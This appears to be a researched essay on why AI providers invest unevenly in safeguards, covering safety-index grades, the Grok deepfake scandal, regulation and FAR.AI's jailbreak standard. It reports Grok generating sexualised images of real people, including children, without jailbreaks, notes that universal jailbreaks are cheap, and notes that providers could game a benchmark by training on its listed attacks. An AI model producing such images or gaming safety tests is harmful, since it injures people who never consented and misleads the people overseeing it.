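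The clearest documented sign of a race comes from the leading providers. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause development, in some cases citing competitors' actions. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that voluntary safety rules are eroding before governments have replaced them. If leading providers weaken their safeguards because others do, the gap in safeguards between providers could shrink without any weaker provider improving.

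### Reasons to spend less and reasons to spend more

The investment example shows how thin margins can keep a provider from buying protection. A provider also has less reason to buy it when the harm falls on other people. Suppose Birch's classifier would prevent $15 million of harm to strangers each year, on top of Birch's own gain of $1 million. The total benefit would be twice the classifier's $8 million cost, but Birch still wouldn't buy it unless the victims could make Birch pay for the harm.

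Weaker safeguards can also attract customers, since someone whose request one service refuses may pay for another that accepts it. In the formula, this makes *W*(*x*) fall as safeguards become stricter. A challenger may rely on such customers more than the market leaders do.

Business customers can reverse the result of this calculation. If a hospital group offered Birch a contract worth $10 million a year in profit on condition that it had the classifier, Birch's gain would rise to $11 million and the classifier would pay for itself. This depends on whether customers can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

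Shared defences lower the cost of safeguards. If a published method reduced the cost of Birch's classifier from $8 million to $500,000, Birch would buy it without any pressure. Some sharing already takes place. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Mitigations* (2025) describes the controls that its members use or study, and says that some, such as classifiers and user monitoring, may also suit companies that build on other developers' models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, offers a template for developers whose models are not yet at the frontier. The template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, begins with cheap preliminary tests, so a small company need not pay for a leading company's full programme.

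### What providers publish

If size or tier determined how much providers invest in safeguards, the difference should show in what they publish about them. Seven experts graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's index, using evidence available by June 3, 2026. The overall score is on a scale from 0 to 4.3. The table shows eight of the companies, and its last column comes from the institute's older comparison of documents for 2025 models.

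| | Overall score | Grade for safety framework | Published its own framework | Tests for biological risk, 2025 models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B− | Yes | Detailed |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Detailed |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Detailed |
| Meta | 1.32 | C− | Yes | Mentioned without methods |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | D− | No | None mentioned |
| SpaceXAI (as xAI) | 0.65 | D | Yes | Four benchmarks |
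| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | None mentioned |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | Not included |

The index's overall scores match the tiers, with a clear gap between Google and Meta. Results from attack tests match the tiers less closely. Alibaba's model scored above Google's on HELM AIR, and FAR.AI estimated that a universal jailbreak for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro costs under $300. The index also grades governance, whistleblowing policies and plans for future AI, which are weak evidence of whether a filter works. It relies mainly on public information, so, as the Institute acknowledges, weak transparency is hard to distinguish from weak practice.

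Company size does little to explain which providers publish safety frameworks. Alibaba is far richer than most AI developers but has not published one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with published policies, including Cohere, a smaller provider that sells mainly to businesses. Cohere's case supports the idea that business customers encourage safeguards, but Mistral's does not, since Mistral also sells to institutions, including defence customers. In China, binding rules may give companies less reason to write a voluntary framework. The index's reviewers attribute Alibaba's rating largely to that regulatory environment and criticise the company for relying on it.

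The documents contain even less about images. Anthropic and OpenAI reported results on a virology test that includes pictures, while xAI gave Grok 4 only the text questions, although Grok 4 accepts images. The test measures a model's knowledge rather than its refusals. OpenAI's system cards do report how its models respond to prohibited requests with pictures, and Google runs an automated test of this kind. The Institute's comparison of 2025 models has no category for such tests, so it can't show whether second-tier providers test their image safeguards. The DeepSeek model in the comparison, R1, accepts only text.

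Second-tier providers have also moved in opposite directions. Meta and xAI both received a D in the winter 2025 edition of the index. In the summer edition six months later, Meta rose to a D+ and xAI fell to an F. Among the eight companies in both editions, the range of grades widened from C+ to D− in winter to C+ to F in summer. Part of this may come from changes to the index, which gained a reviewer and two indicators. One of the new indicators covers major safety incidents, and xAI had just had a very large one.

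### Grok and photographs of real people

In the second half of December 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok gained an image-editing feature, according to NDTV Profit's *'No Place In Europe'*. Users of X, a social network in the same corporate group, could tag Grok below a photograph and ask for a change. Many asked it to undress real people, including children. Grok often complied without a jailbreak and posted the results publicly. The victims were neither the users nor xAI's customers, so this was harm to others in the sense of the investment example.

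The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* dates the surge from December 31, after Elon Musk, who controls both companies, shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. It reports an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. The problem seems to have started slightly earlier. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* describes an AI Forensics study of posts from December 25 to January 1, in which 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire". Google's Gemini classified about 2% of those people as appearing to be 18 or younger. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

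| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 5, 2026 | Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacts X |
| January 8 | X restricts the feature for the first time |
| January 12 | Ofcom opens a formal investigation |
| January 26 | The European Commission opens an investigation |
| October 14 | Ofcom says it has gathered its evidence and will now decide whether X broke the law |
| December 2 | An EU ban on AI systems that make such images starts to apply |

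The first restriction came eight days after the surge began and three days after Ofcom's first contact. Later in January, Ofcom confirmed that X had taken measures to stop the Grok account from creating intimate images, as Mondaq's *Ofcom's Investigations Into AI Platforms* reports. A Commission spokesman said that limiting the images was not enough and that they had to disappear completely, according to El Español's *Bruselas lanza otro expediente sancionador contra X por las imágenes sexualizadas* (2026). Reuters found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said that the subjects had not consented, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). By October, SpaceXAI had added further restrictions for British users of the separate Grok app.

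X might have caught the problem before release. The Commission is examining whether X should have sent it a risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the network (Nairametrics, *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes*, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three yearly risk reports X had published under EU law assessed Grok. One rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

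The company's stated reason for resisting changes was free speech. Social Media Today's *EU Launches New Investigation Into X Over Grok-Generated Images* paraphrases Musk as making that argument, and Computer Weekly reports that he accused the UK of looking for an excuse for censorship. Other motives are inferences. Vergnolle argues that the company removed safeguards or never built them for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. Grok's "spicy mode", which produced explicit sexual content, is consistent with permissiveness being a selling point, but doesn't prove that anyone expected or wanted the abuse of real people's photographs.

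Thin margins are a less convincing explanation. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, while Grok had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. With that many users, a larger team would have added very little to the cost per user. I think permissiveness and the fact that others bear the harm explain the small team better than a lack of money does.

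The Grok deepfake scandal is also mixed evidence on how much a scandal hurts a provider. It led to restrictions, investigations in several countries and a new EU law. Yet the Commission's inquiry was still open in early December, and Ofcom had not issued even a provisional decision by mid-October. Fines can be large, up to 6% of yearly turnover in the EU. In the UK, the limit is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). But a provider that expects a fine to take years, or never to come, will give it much less weight.

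### How laws treat size

A fine set as a percentage of revenue does little to change Birch's choice, because it shrinks with Birch's revenue while the price of the classifier stays the same. In the UK, however, the maximum fine is fixed at £18 million for companies with less than £180 million in revenue. That is more than 10% of their revenue, so small companies can lose a larger share than big ones.

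American state laws often exempt smaller developers. Illinois's SB 315 covers only developers with more than $500 million in revenue. The Future of Life Institute lists it with California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as laws that are in force or due to take effect. A revenue threshold spares start-ups a burden like Birch's 19.5%, but it may also exempt a small company with a capable model. SB 315 does not exempt the whole second tier, since Meta's revenue is well above the threshold.

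*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that no existing law or current proposal requires developers, even covered ones, to have safety practices that deal adequately with the risks. It also describes how the US government restricted Anthropic's most capable models in June 2026 and asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6 temporarily. Such pressure affects the most capable models first, so it could strengthen the leading providers' safeguards and widen the gap between them and other providers.

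The EU's AI Act bases its thresholds on the model rather than the company's revenue, so a small company that trains a very large model has the same duties as a large company that does. Providers of general-purpose models must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, with some exemptions for open models. Stricter duties, including adversarial testing and reducing serious risks, apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that enforcement of the Act began on August 2, 2026. Mayer Brown (2026), a law firm, notes that a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, became applicable on July 27.

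The ban on AI-generated intimate images in those amendments covers systems made to produce non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material, and systems that a provider puts on the market without reasonable safety measures against such use, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026). The second part matters most for general-purpose image editors such as Grok's, because a provider can break the law by leaving out a safeguard. The European Parliament's earlier version would have exempted systems with effective safety measures, according to the Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

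The ban started to apply on December 2, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (The Brussels Times, *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback*). For small and medium-sized companies, the Act applies the lower limit, so unlike in the UK, the fixed amount doesn't add to their incentive to invest in safeguards. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, so it is still unsettled what counts as a reasonable measure.

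Early enforcement looks uneven. On the first day of the EU ban on sexualized deepfakes, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta for information about the spread of undressing apps through their services. But UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*, citing Politico, reports a think tank's finding that nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day. It also says that Austria, Belgium and Croatia had not yet appointed regulators for the AI Act. Weak enforcement may widen the differences between providers that the ban could otherwise narrow, because a careful provider pays for safeguards anyway, while one that expects no inspection can save the money.

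### FAR.AI's Minimal Standard

FAR.AI proposes to narrow the gap between providers by raising the weakest to a common minimum. Its Minimal Standard for Safeguards, published with its leaderboard in July 2026, covers the leaderboard's five domains, which range from chemical weapons to cyberattacks. A model meets the standard if no known or easily found combination of the common jailbreaks it lists can reliably get usable help in these domains. Timm and colleagues argue that developers can reach this level with defences that competitors already use and have described publicly.

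They recommend that providers layer their safeguards by monitoring the model's reasoning and internal signals, checking requests and replies with separate filters, and training the model to put the developer's instructions above the user's. The filters should also check text extracted from pictures and other inputs, and take earlier messages into account. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that governments could require the Standard when they buy AI services. Like the hospital contract, such a rule would make customers of a provider like Birch depend on the safeguard.

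The argument for a minimum level of safeguards is that attackers can choose the weakest service, so an improvement there may prevent more harm than the same improvement at the strongest. Google's and SpaceXAI's models both fell short of the Standard, which suggests that a lack of money is not the only obstacle.

Timm and colleagues describe the necessary defences as low-cost, but the leading providers took more than a year to develop the strongest safeguards. A small provider can copy a published design for less than it cost to develop, but it still has to pay to adapt, test and run it. FAR.AI does not estimate that cost.

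A provider could also train against the listed techniques without fixing the underlying weakness, as Alder did with its narrow repair. The testing program can generate more than 100 million combinations, so memorising individual prompts is useless, but the combinations all come from the same 67 techniques. Like the leaderboard, the Standard leaves out adaptive attacks, and FAR.AI says that passing it doesn't make a model secure. The Standard's definition also sets no limit on refusals of harmless requests, so a provider could pass by refusing most chemistry requests.

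The proposal works poorly for open-weight models, because downloaded copies run without the developer's filters and monitoring. The Standard also would not have prevented the Grok affair, because it does not cover sexualised images.

The measure of success in FAR.AI's Standard is also open to dispute. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, a report from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is no agreed way to judge whether safeguards work or to compare them between models. It makes seven recommendations for biology alone, and asks how safeguards should strengthen as models become more capable. FAR.AI's Standard instead applies the same test to every model, so a weak model that could give little help with a weapon would need the same protection as a leading one.
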